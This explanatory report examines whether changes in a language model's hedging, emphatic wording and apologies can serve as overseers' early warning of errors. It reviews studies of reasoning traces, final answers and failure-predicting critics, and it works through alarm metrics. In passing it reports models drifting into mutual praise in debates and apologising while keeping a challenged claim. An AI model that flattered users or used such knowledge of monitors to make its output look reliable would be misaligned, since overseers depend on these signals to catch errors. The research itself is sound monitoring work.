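# Drift in a language model's hedging and certainty as a warning of errors

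## What drift in certainty language is and how to test it as a warning

A language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, can write that a file "might be corrupted" at one point and that it "is definitely corrupted" at another. Drift in certainty language is a change in how often such wording appears compared with earlier in the same session. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, from first prompt to last output. In an agent run, the model carries out a task over many steps, often with tools. Drift might be a useful warning for people who supervise models, because a model whose wording grows more tentative, more emphatic or more apologetic may be about to make more mistakes. Testing is needed to show whether this happens reliably enough to justify pausing a session or calling in a reviewer, but most published studies test a related question instead.

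### Hedges, intensifiers and apologies

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, as in "the server might be down" or "I think the total is 40". An intensifier, which linguists also call a booster, strengthens commitment, as in "the server is definitely down". An apology acknowledges a fault, as in "sorry, I misread the date".

The study of hedges goes back to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in *Hedges* (1973) that category membership comes in degrees, so that a robin is more of a bird than a penguin is. He gave the name "hedges" to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". His list included "sort of" and "roughly" as well as "very" and "really", two groups that later writers separate. The list also had little to do with doubt, since someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" may be quite sure of the facts about penguins.

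Ken Hyland moved the study of hedging towards the writer's commitment. Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, counted hedges and boosters in 56 research articles from eight disciplines and interviewed academics about them. His overview *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) defines hedging as wording that shows either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. A hedge is therefore only partial evidence of doubt, even in human language. A writer who is fully convinced may still hedge to be precise, to limit the damage if the claim later proves wrong, or to leave the reader room to disagree. Speakers also hedge to soften criticism and invite a partner's input, according to *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024).

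Apologies refer to mistakes already made. A typical example among the ChatGPT replies in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) is "I apologize for the mistake in my previous response."

### Why an overseer might want the signal

An overseer, whether a person or a monitoring program, can estimate a model's uncertainty in other ways, but each has a drawback. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) describe the main ones in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. Reading the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words takes little computation, but the companies behind the leading commercial models often withhold them. Running the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree needs no inside access, but it multiplies the computation required. It can also be impractical in an agent run, since a step that sent an email or deleted a file is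 hard to repeat. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is easy, but in the paper's multiple-choice tests, those numbers matched actual accuracy less closely than the other three methods did, including the model's own hedged wording.

Counting words requires only the transcript, with no access to the model's weights and no second run, and it works on old logs as well as live sessions. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) used the number of hedge words in a response as a score, called "In-Dialogue Uncertainty", but did not aim to build a perfect measure.

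### From words to a drift score

The hedging rate is the share of sentences that contain at least one hedge from a short list: "might", "may", "could", "perhaps", "possibly", "probably", "seems" and "I think". A program splits each turn into sentences and marks the ones that contain a listed hedge.

Suppose a model is helping to repair a data import. In turn 4, it writes: "The import fails because the date column holds text. Converting it with the parser fixes that. The second file has the same fault. It probably came from the same export. I have corrected both files." One of the five sentences contains a hedge, so the rate is 20%. In turn 31, it writes: "The totals still differ by 14 rows. The filter might be dropping blank dates. I think the join could also be duplicating some orders. Perhaps the export changed overnight. I have rerun the script." Three of the five sentences contain a hedge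 (the third sentence has two, but counts once), so the rate is 60%. With turn 4 as the session's baseline, the drift is 60 − 20 = +40 percentage points. A real baseline would pool many early turns, because one hedge in a five-sentence turn moves the rate by 20 points. The same subtraction works for intensifiers and apologies, and a fall counts as drift too.

Researchers also use other formulas. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) studied how four models explain their verdicts on personal dilemmas from Reddit. They subtracted the number of uncertainty markers from the number of confidence markers, expressed the result per 100 words, and compared each explanation of an altered dilemma with the model's explanation of the original. With the list above, that formula gives about −2.9 for turn 4 and −11.8 for turn 31. Hedging roughly quadrupled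 by this measure but tripled by the share of sentences, so raw figures from studies that use different formulas can't be compared directly.

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, divided the same difference by the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They warn that the score measures how assertive the language sounds, not true certainty. One of their models, DeepSeek, scored low on confidence, they suspect partly because they had left its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working, in the output. The trace and the final answer should therefore be scored separately.

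### What word lists miss

Many words on the list have other uses. "You may close the window" gives permission, and "could you send the log?" is a polite request. "This is not definitely the cause" contains an intensifier but weakens the claim. A sentence can also express doubt without any listed word, as in "I have not been able to confirm this". Intensifiers are less reliable markers than hedges. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that its booster list may have been unreliable because it included "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well".

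The result also depends on which word list is used. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts "approximately", "often" and "typically" as uncertainty markers in reasoning traces, though these words can also state a fact without expressing doubt. Large lists can contain many irrelevant terms. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), three reviewers judged that 104 of the 536 terms in a clinical list pointed towards neither certainty nor uncertainty, while 386 pointed towards uncertainty and 46 towards certainty.

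Human raters can also disagree about how certain an answer sounds. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters sorted model answers into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.498 at first and 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored again. Their scheme classes "likely" as qualified, whereas *CEDAR-GRPO* counts it as an uncertainty marker. "It is likely a timeout" would therefore raise the hedging rate under *CEDAR-GRPO*'s scheme but not under theirs.

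An English list matches nothing in a Japanese transcript, and translating the list only partly fixes this. Japanese speakers often soften a claim with a particle at the end of the sentence, as Terranova and colleagues note. People also interpret equally strong wording differently across languages. Their Italian and Hindi annotators interpreted the weakest expressions as more confident than English, French and German annotators did.

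Even a perfect list would pick up changes unrelated to error, such as those caused by a shift in subject matter. The articles Hyland studied had 18.5 hedges per thousand words in philosophy and 9.6 in physics. The medical source texts in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words, about three times as many as its other corpus. Subtracting the session's baseline removes such differences only while the session stays on one subject. If a user switches from spreadsheets to medical symptoms halfway through, the hedging rate will probably rise whether or not the answers get worse.

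Certainty language can also drift because of the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial policy topics for 20 turns while another model scored the wording. Between the opening and closing turns, the average hedging score fell from 0.387 to 0.098, and agreement with the other side rose from 0.279 to 0.688. The debaters had drifted into politeness and mutual praise. Parfenova and colleagues likewise found that every model grew more assertive over rounds of group discussion. An alarm triggered by a drop in hedging would respond to this kind of drift, but neither result links it to mistakes.

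### Scoring an alarm

An alarm is a rule that flags or pauses a session when a measured signal crosses a threshold. The simplest version flags any single answer that contains a hedge. Suppose an overseer applies it to 100 answers and then checks all of them (the figures are invented):

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

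The base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong, is 20 of 100, or 20%. Precision, the share of alarms set off by wrong answers, is 12 of 28, or 43%. Recall, the share of wrong answers that set off the alarm, is 12 of 20, or 60%. The false positive rate, the share of right answers that set off the alarm, is 16 of 80, or 20%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes how well a signal performs without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table yields 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Only the wrong answer is flagged in 768 pairs, and only the right one in 128. The other 704 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (768 + 704/2) / 1,600 = 0.70. In Sadi and colleagues' study, the wording separated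 wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.56.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, but AUROC does not. If recall stays at 60% and the false positive rate at 20%, but only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, the alarm catches 3 errors and flags 19 right answers. Precision drops to 14%, while AUROC stays at 0.70. The same arithmetic applies to whole sessions, provided that the signal and the outcome both describe sessions.

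### Three claims

The evidence on certainty language bears on three separate claims:

- The correlation claim: hedged answers are more often wrong than unhedged ones.
- The warning claim: a change in wording within a session comes before a rise in errors.
- The intervention claim: acting on the change improves results.

Testing the correlation claim means comparing answers with each other, while testing the warning claim means comparing a session with its own earlier turns. A model may hedge more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, which is enough to produce a correlation. But if hard and easy questions arrive in a steady mix, its hedging rate stays flat. If the model then misreads a file at turn 10 and builds on the misreading in plain declarative sentences, it makes more errors with no change in its hedging rate, even though hedged answers may still be more likely to be wrong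 on average.

Another difficulty is that a large rise in hedging can correspond to a much smaller rise in errors. In the table, 43% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 11% of the rest. If the share of flagged answers rises from 28% to 48% and those two error rates hold, the expected number of wrong answers per 100 rises from 20 to about 26. An alarm would have to distinguish those six extra errors from ordinary variation.

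The two claims also differ in timing. A leading signal changes before the errors occur, and a lagging signal changes after them. If a model makes a mistake at turn 12, the user objects at turn 13 and the model apologises at turn 14, then apologies will be more common in failed sessions. A study that scores whole transcripts could report a high AUROC for apologies, even though this one came too late to warn anyone about turn 12. An apology also doesn't reliably confirm that a mistake occurred, because it can be a response to the objection alone. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with scripted objections and collected 32,340 replies. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those replies kept the original claim.

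A lagging signal can still have some use if errors cluster, because one admitted mistake may mean another is more likely. The test should compute drift only from text up to a given turn and count only the errors after it. It should also compare sessions with the same number of known errors at that turn, so that drift isn't credited with information the overseer already had. A hedge inside a wrong answer can prompt a check of that answer before anyone uses it, but it doesn't predict whether the next answer will be wrong.

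Intervening on a warning can make results worse even when the warning predicts failure accurately. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether its task would fail. The critic reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning message. On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38% because it disrupted work that was going well. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most a few points on the same tasks.

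Their account of this needs three quantities. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention could pay only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, and in the full test the warning message raised success by 2.8 points. An agent that usually succeeds sits far on the wrong side of such a threshold. The critic did not work by counting hedges, but nothing in the formula depends on where the alarm comes from.

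Passing the warning to a person carries a similar risk. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to an AI worker's turns to warn its partner. When all the wrong turns and no others were hedged, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When the hedges were placed according to the worker's own uncertainty, they fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones, a precision of 69%. Acceptance of the wrong turns then fell by 16 points, which was not statistically significant, and acceptance of the right ones fell from 87% to 49%. If every turn had the same number of readers, the hedges prevented about as many acceptances of right turns as of wrong ones.

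## Uncertainty words in reasoning traces

A model that reasons before answering can write thousands of words of working, which provides far more text in which to count uncertainty words than a short final answer does. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) tests whether doubtful wording in that working indicates a wrong answer. The study compares finished traces with each other, so it bears on the correlation claim.

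### How the test worked

The team used DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025 that show users their complete traces. Each model worked through 4,428 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of math problems up to olympiad level, and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test across many subjects. The model gave a stated confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer.

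An automatic grader built for Omni-MATH graded the mathematics answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a human expert and OpenAI's o3-mini graded every answer separately. They agreed on about 94% of the answers, and the analysis excludes the rest.

The team calculated each trace's hedging rate from a list of 42 words and phrases. The list measures hedging in mathematics only roughly. It includes "would", "should", "rather" and "quite", so "the sum would then be 12" counts as hedged, and it omits "maybe" and "I think".

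### Hedging rate and accuracy

In all four combinations of model and benchmark, traces with more hedging led to right answers less often, but the relationship was weak:

| Benchmark | Model | Right answers | Correlation of hedging rate with accuracy | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
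| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.54 |

The last column converts the correlations to AUROC and is not a published result. The conversion assumes that the hedging rates of right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width. It is useful because a correlation shrinks when nearly all answers are wrong, as on Humanity's Last Exam, while AUROC does not. Even in the best case, ranking answers by hedging rate would put a right answer as riskier than a wrong one about a third of the time. The correlation for Claude on Humanity's Last Exam was not statistically significant.

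The median hedging rate differed more clearly between the benchmarks, at about 10% on Omni-MATH and about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. Hedging seems to rise when questions get much harder, although part of the gap may come from subject matter, since Humanity's Last Exam also covers subjects other than mathematics.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also searched for words associated with right or wrong answers without starting from a list. For each word that appeared in at least 300 traces in every dataset, they divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the average accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH, "guess" scored 0.42 and "stuck" scored 0.51. Traces containing "guess" led to a right answer about 30% of the time, compared with 72.5% overall. The estimates for Humanity's Last Exam are much less certain because each model got fewer than 200 questions right. For example, "stuck" scored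 0.81 in Claude's traces, with a margin of error of ±0.32.

Confident wording did not help predict correct answers. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy in every dataset, and the effect was small enough to be due to chance. The other words at the top of the ranking, such as "solve", "therefore" and "equation", are typical of mathematics, where both models did slightly better than their average on Humanity's Last Exam.

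### The five-word rule

The simplest detector in the study marks an answer as wrong if its reasoning trace contains any of the words "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" or "involved". These are the first five on a list of 25 words associated with low accuracy.

The study scores this rule with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a yes-or-no prediction matches a yes-or-no outcome. It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for no relationship and −1 when every prediction is the wrong way round. Call flagged wrong answers *TP*, missed wrong answers *FN*, flagged right answers *FP* and unflagged right answers *TN*. Then

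MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The Omni-MATH test set held 517 wrong and 517 right answers. The rule flagged 317 of the wrong ones and 160 of the right ones, so

MCC = (317 × 357 − 160 × 200) / √(477 × 517 × 517 × 557) = 0.305.

On Humanity's Last Exam, with only 70 wrong and 70 right answers, the MCC was 0.215. A small neural network that used all 25 words reached 0.354 and 0.229.

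Stated confidence did far worse, with an MCC of 0.065 on Omni-MATH and 0.085 on Humanity's Last Exam, but the comparison was unfair. The paper's text describes the baseline as a threshold on stated confidence, while a table caption describes a coin flip weighted by it. Either way, the baseline flagged only 55 of the 1,034 answers on Omni-MATH and one of the 140 on Humanity's Last Exam. Both models usually claimed to be very sure, so the test should have looked for the best cutoff, which might be 95% rather than 50%.

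The team also seems to have chosen the words using the same data on which it then tested them, and it chose words associated with low accuracy on both benchmarks. Even the results from training on one benchmark and testing on the other are therefore somewhat optimistic.

A sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers also hides how the base rate affects precision. On the full Omni-MATH set, about 29% of answers were wrong. With the same recall (61%) and false positive rate (31%), the rule's precision would be about 45%. On Humanity's Last Exam, its precision would be about 94%, but flagging every answer would achieve 91%.

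### Doubt, subject or length

Many of the 25 words, including "four", "positions", "called", "combination" and "constraints", have nothing to do with doubt. Some of them are common in counting problems, and both models were weak at discrete mathematics, the branch that includes counting. DeepSeek-R1 got 58% of those problems right, compared with 78% in algebra. "Angle" appears on a longer version of the list, and geometry was another weak area. The detector therefore works partly by detecting the type of question. That can help an overseer choose which answers to check, but in a live session a change of subject alone could set it off.

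Length causes a similar problem. The longer list ends with ordinary words such as "on", "an" and "be", and a long trace is more likely than a short one to contain any given word. Long traces were also more often wrong on Omni-MATH, where DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points per extra 1,000 words. Length can't explain everything, because it was the least useful feature in the neural network tests. But a rule based on whether a word has appeared at all is badly suited to long sessions, where "hard" or "involved" will eventually appear.

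Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem is one way to separate doubt from difficulty. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) had a small reasoning model attempt each of 500 mathematics problems 16 times. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" were only slightly more common in wrong attempts than in right ones, at 6.7 versus 5.8 per 1,000 tokens on competition problems and 7.7 versus 6.9 on school problems. Length was more informative. Treating longer attempts as more likely to be wrong gave an AUROC of 0.72 on the competition problems and 0.64 on the school problems.

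*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) analyzed traces from six open-weight reasoning models, statistically controlling for the problem, the model and the length of the trace. On visual puzzles, wrong traces still had 0.43 more markers such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters, or roughly one extra marker per page. On a test of relational reasoning, wrong traces instead had more repetition, although each model made only five to eight errors there. Hedging therefore helps predict errors beyond what the difficulty of the question predicts, at least on some tasks, but much less than a comparison across questions of varying difficulty suggests. Differences in task difficulty also confound monitors of agents.

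### Newer models

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen steeply since DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were released. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If the five-word rule kept its recall and false positive rate but only 26% of answers were wrong, as that score implies, its precision would fall from about 94% to about 34%. There is also little reason to expect the same five words to work, since each generation of models has its own habits of phrasing.

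The closest thing to a replication on newer models is Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*. They tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-oss-120b, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Their measure takes into account whether the model follows up on its doubts:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checking phrases + 1).

Checking phrases include "let me check" and "verify". A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 2, and one with six hedges and eleven checking phrases scores 0.5. A program builds separate word lists for each model from 90 of that model's traces, without knowing which answers were right.

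The ratio's AUROC averaged 0.751 across the 21 pairs of model and benchmark. That is well above the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for wording in final answers, though the questions and models differ. Stated confidence reached 0.745, and the two signals combined reached 0.790. Words had a large advantage over stated confidence in the 2025 study, but not here. For four of the seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence beat the ratio on all three benchmarks. Combining stated confidence with trace length instead of the ratio gave 0.775, and the difference from 0.790 was not statistically significant.

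In Pandey and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the reasoning traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of the answers from those traces were right, compared with about 80% overall. These figures imply that about 25% of the answers with at least one hedge in the trace were wrong, so an alarm that fired on any hedge would catch around 95% of the errors but would flag three-quarters of all answers. The absence of hedging is therefore a much better reason to skip checking an answer than the presence of hedging is to check it. Some of this difference probably arises because a model has little to hedge about on easy questions.

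The result also depends on how much of the trace users can see. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash provided only summaries of their reasoning. Over half of Claude's summaries contained no hedges, but only 7 of Gemini's 775 had none, and just four of those seven led to correct answers. Pandey and colleagues did not test what happens when a prompt or an update changes a model's style, which could make an alarm based on drift misfire.

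### Explanations of classroom labels

A similar pattern appears in text that models write to justify a decision. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers said in 63 transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models used six "talk moves" as labels, such as restating a student's answer or pressing for a reason, and briefly explained each one they assigned. The researchers compared the resulting 30,300 labels with labels from trained educators.

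According to the paper, explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on tentative words such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". Causal words such as "because" were more common in explanations of right labels, at 0.18 per 100 words against 0.12. That difference is of little use for judging a single label, because even in explanations of right labels a causal word appears about once in 550 words, and a typical explanation is a sentence or two long. The frequency of contrast words such as "but" did not differ significantly.

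A classifier trained on all the words in the explanations predicted whether a label was right with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.83. The published figures imply that close to half of the labels were wrong, so always giving the same verdict could score about 0.70. The classifier also learned from much more than hedging. For the "restating" label, for example, "verbatim" predicted a right label and "clarify" a wrong one. Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder to detect (0.75) than those by GPT-5 and o3 (above 0.85).

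It is also unclear whether the tentative words express the model's doubt. The paper's example of hedging in a wrong explanation describes a teacher "clarifying the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". Here, "might" is part of the classroom discussion. The model's own claim, that the teacher is rephrasing a question, is not hedged.

### Change within a trace

None of these comparisons measures drift. The closest Vanhoyweghen and colleagues came was testing whether the mood of a trace shifts. They asked o3-mini to score the most positive and most negative moments in each trace from −1 to 1, and to note which came first. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest when the mood was steady or rose by about 0.1, and lower when it shifted further in either direction. On Humanity's Last Exam there was no pattern, and adding the mood score to the 25 words did not noticeably improve predictions.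 The measure also can't serve as a live warning, because nobody can identify the most negative moment of a trace until it is complete.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured drift in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. They counted the hedges in each step of a trace and fitted a straight line through the counts, so a positive slope means that hedging grows as the reasoning goes on. The slope is one of 11 features in a detector called TRACT, along with measures such as the number of steps and how similar the vocabulary is across ten traces for the same question. When the researchers removed the lines announcing the answer, TRACT's AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 across five models and four benchmarks. They tested the features only in groups, so the slope's own contribution is unknown.

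Hedges late in a trace may also not mean that the model is still uncertain. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) identified when a model's answer had settled by cutting its trace off after each sentence and making it answer at once. In traces where reasoning had clearly changed the model's answer or its confidence, the answer often settled long before the end. Gemma 4 typically settled after 13–23% of the trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Altering a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's text after that point left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs, compared with 61% for the text before it. Yet the model kept hedging and rechecking its work after its answer had settled.

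Some systems already use hesitation words to trigger action during a trace. *TrigReason* (2026) describes one that pairs a small reasoning model with a larger one and monitors the small model's text for them. The list comes from 960 traces by two small models and contains phrases that consistently conveyed hesitation, whether or not they predicted a wrong answer. In a model that behaves like Gemma 4, many of those phrases could appear after the answer has stopped changing.

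## Unprompted hedges in answers to factual questions

Many chatbots show only a final answer, so an overseer has no reasoning trace to search. The answer may still contain unprompted hedges, which a model writes without any instruction to express doubt. Sadi and colleagues measured how often these hedges appear in right and wrong answers to factual questions, and whether they become more common when a question lacks information the model needs. The study compares separate answers, so it tests the correlation claim.

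### The paired design

The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. It gave five open-weight models two versions of each of 142 questions from public test sets, with the same correct answer for both versions. In the full version of one question, the team asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The reduced version left out the referent, the person or thing the question is about, and read "Of which tribe was this chief?" A careful model would ask which chief the user means. A model that replies "Apache" is marked correct, but only because it guessed the right chief.

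Comparing two versions of the same question, one with information missing, helps to separate the effect of the missing information from the effect of the question's difficulty. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, found that vague queries were more common among those with a high risk of a made-up answer. But people may ask vaguer questions about harder subjects, and comparing different queries can't rule out difficulty as the cause.

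Raters marked each answer as right or wrong and classified its wording as hedged, qualified or assertive. The qualified category included plain statements. Replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer counted as neither right nor wrong.

### A clear association and a weak detector

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. The published percentages imply these counts:

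| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, after adjusting for differences between questions and between language models. If hedging were unrelated to errors, an association at least this strong would occur by chance in about one in 5,000 studies. But the AUROC was only 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

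These results are compatible because an odds ratio compares two frequencies in relative terms and can be large when both are low. In the table, the odds of a hedge are 128/390 = 0.33 for wrong answers and 72/579 = 0.12 for right ones, a ratio of about 2.6 before the adjustment for questions and models. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal depends instead on the absolute gap between recall and the false positive rate:

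AUROC = 0.5 + (recall − false positive rate) / 2 = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57.

The published 0.56 is slightly lower because it uses all three wording categories. A signal that flagged 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would have an odds ratio of 36. Collecting more answers would make the estimate of 2.45 more precise, but would not make a hedge any more informative about the answer that contains it.

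Only about 60% of unhedged answers were right here, compared with about 96% of answers from unhedged reasoning traces in the study by Pandey and colleagues. The models and questions differ, but an overseer can't assume that a rule for skipping checks that works for reasoning traces will also work for final answers.

Intensifiers were too rare to help identify errors. Only 2.1% of wrong answers, or about 11, were assertive, and the published AUROC implies that no more than about 11 right answers were. An alarm triggered by words like "definitely" would have missed around 98% of the errors. There are also too few cases to tell whether assertive answers are wrong more often than plain ones. Drift would be hard to detect too, because an overseer would need over a thousand answers from before the change and as many from after it to reliably detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

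### What happened when the referent was missing

The models answered 98.3% of the full questions. When the referent was removed from the questions, they asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% and answered the rest. The error rate among answered questions rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, removing the referent turned a right answer into a wrong one 97 times and a wrong answer into a right one 20 times.

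The share of wrong answers with a hedge went from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If hedges were a sign of guessing, they should have become much more common on these errors. This comparison was not among the registered hypotheses.

Hedging on right answers doubled, from 8.2% to 16.4%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers containing a hedge rose from about 14% to 22%. Missing information therefore led to more hedging, but the extra hedges did little to distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. Someone monitoring thousands of conversations might notice such a rise if users began to send incomplete questions. In a single session, a rise of 8 percentage points means one or two extra hedged answers in 20, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

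By the same arithmetic, about 49% of unhedged answers to reduced questions, where the referent was missing, were also wrong, compared with about 35% for full questions. The model stated which referent it had assumed, or pointed out that context was missing, in only 27 of its 471 answers to reduced questions.

Requests for clarification were a much better sign of an incomplete question than hedges were, because the models almost never produced such requests when the question was complete. An overseer should count these requests separately from hedges. They often contain phrases like "I'm not sure", but asking which chief the user means is not an error.

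### Differences between models

The models asked for clarification about equally often, on 32% to 36% of the reduced questions, but they differed more in their errors and their wording:

| Model | Errors, full question | Errors, referent removed | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
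| Gemma 3 27B | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

Each model made only about 100 errors, so the figures in the last column could be off by up to 10 points either way, but the 20-point gap between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 still suggests that a threshold set for one version of a model may not suit the next. The gap doesn't show that Gemma 4's hedges are more useful, because the paper gives this breakdown only for wrong answers, and Gemma 4 may also hedge more often when it is right.

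### How the labels and settings affect the figures

The 75.3% figure depends on how the raters separated hedged from qualified wording, which they agreed on only after a second round of scoring. They counted "likely" as qualified, so some answers without a hedge still express mild doubt. More errors would count as hedged under a broader word list.

The labels for right and wrong also needed correction because both raters had counted many requests for clarification as errors. With help from an AI assistant, the team reviewed the relevant replies and reclassified 247. Otherwise, replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" would have remained labeled as errors and probably made doubtful wording look more predictive than it was. The models also never saw the answer options that 14 of the questions referred to. Excluding these questions changes the error rates to 34.1% and 48.8%,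 so the effect of the missing referent remains.

The settings may have suppressed hedging, because the models were instructed to give accurate and concise answers and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest level. Each question also had no earlier turns to serve as a baseline, so the experiment can't show whether a change in hedging comes before errors in a session.

### Other measurements of final answers

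*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a similarly weak signal in a different set of ten models. It tested them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that many models get wrong. The team trained a small model on human ratings to score how confident each answer sounded, rather than counting words. The AUROC averaged 0.56 across the ten models. Seven, including GPT-5, scored between 0.47 and 0.55, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.62 and GPT-5-mini 0.76.

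The higher scores may partly reflect refusals, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence, whereas Sadi and colleagues excluded such replies. Scores also varied with the question set. GPT-5-mini's score dropped to 0.54 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.47 on SimpleQA to 0.63 on NQ-Open.

Instructing the models to hedge when uncertain raised the average on SimpleQA to 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5 only from 0.50 to 0.53. GPT-5's hedging also improved substantially when it could reason for about 1,000 tokens before answering. This suggests that the low reasoning settings in Sadi and colleagues' experiment made hedges look less useful than they can be.

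Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, asked five open-weight models for one-sentence answers and had three of the models rate how confident all the answers sounded. The ratings' AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.62 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 0.50 on SQuAD 2.0, whose questions concern a supplied passage. The average rating was 0.83 on TruthfulQA and 0.84 on SQuAD 2.0, although accuracy was 49% and 56%, respectively. Token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers both had AUROCs of about 0.65 on SQuAD 2.0, but on TruthfulQA they exceeded the ratings' AUROC by less than 0.03.

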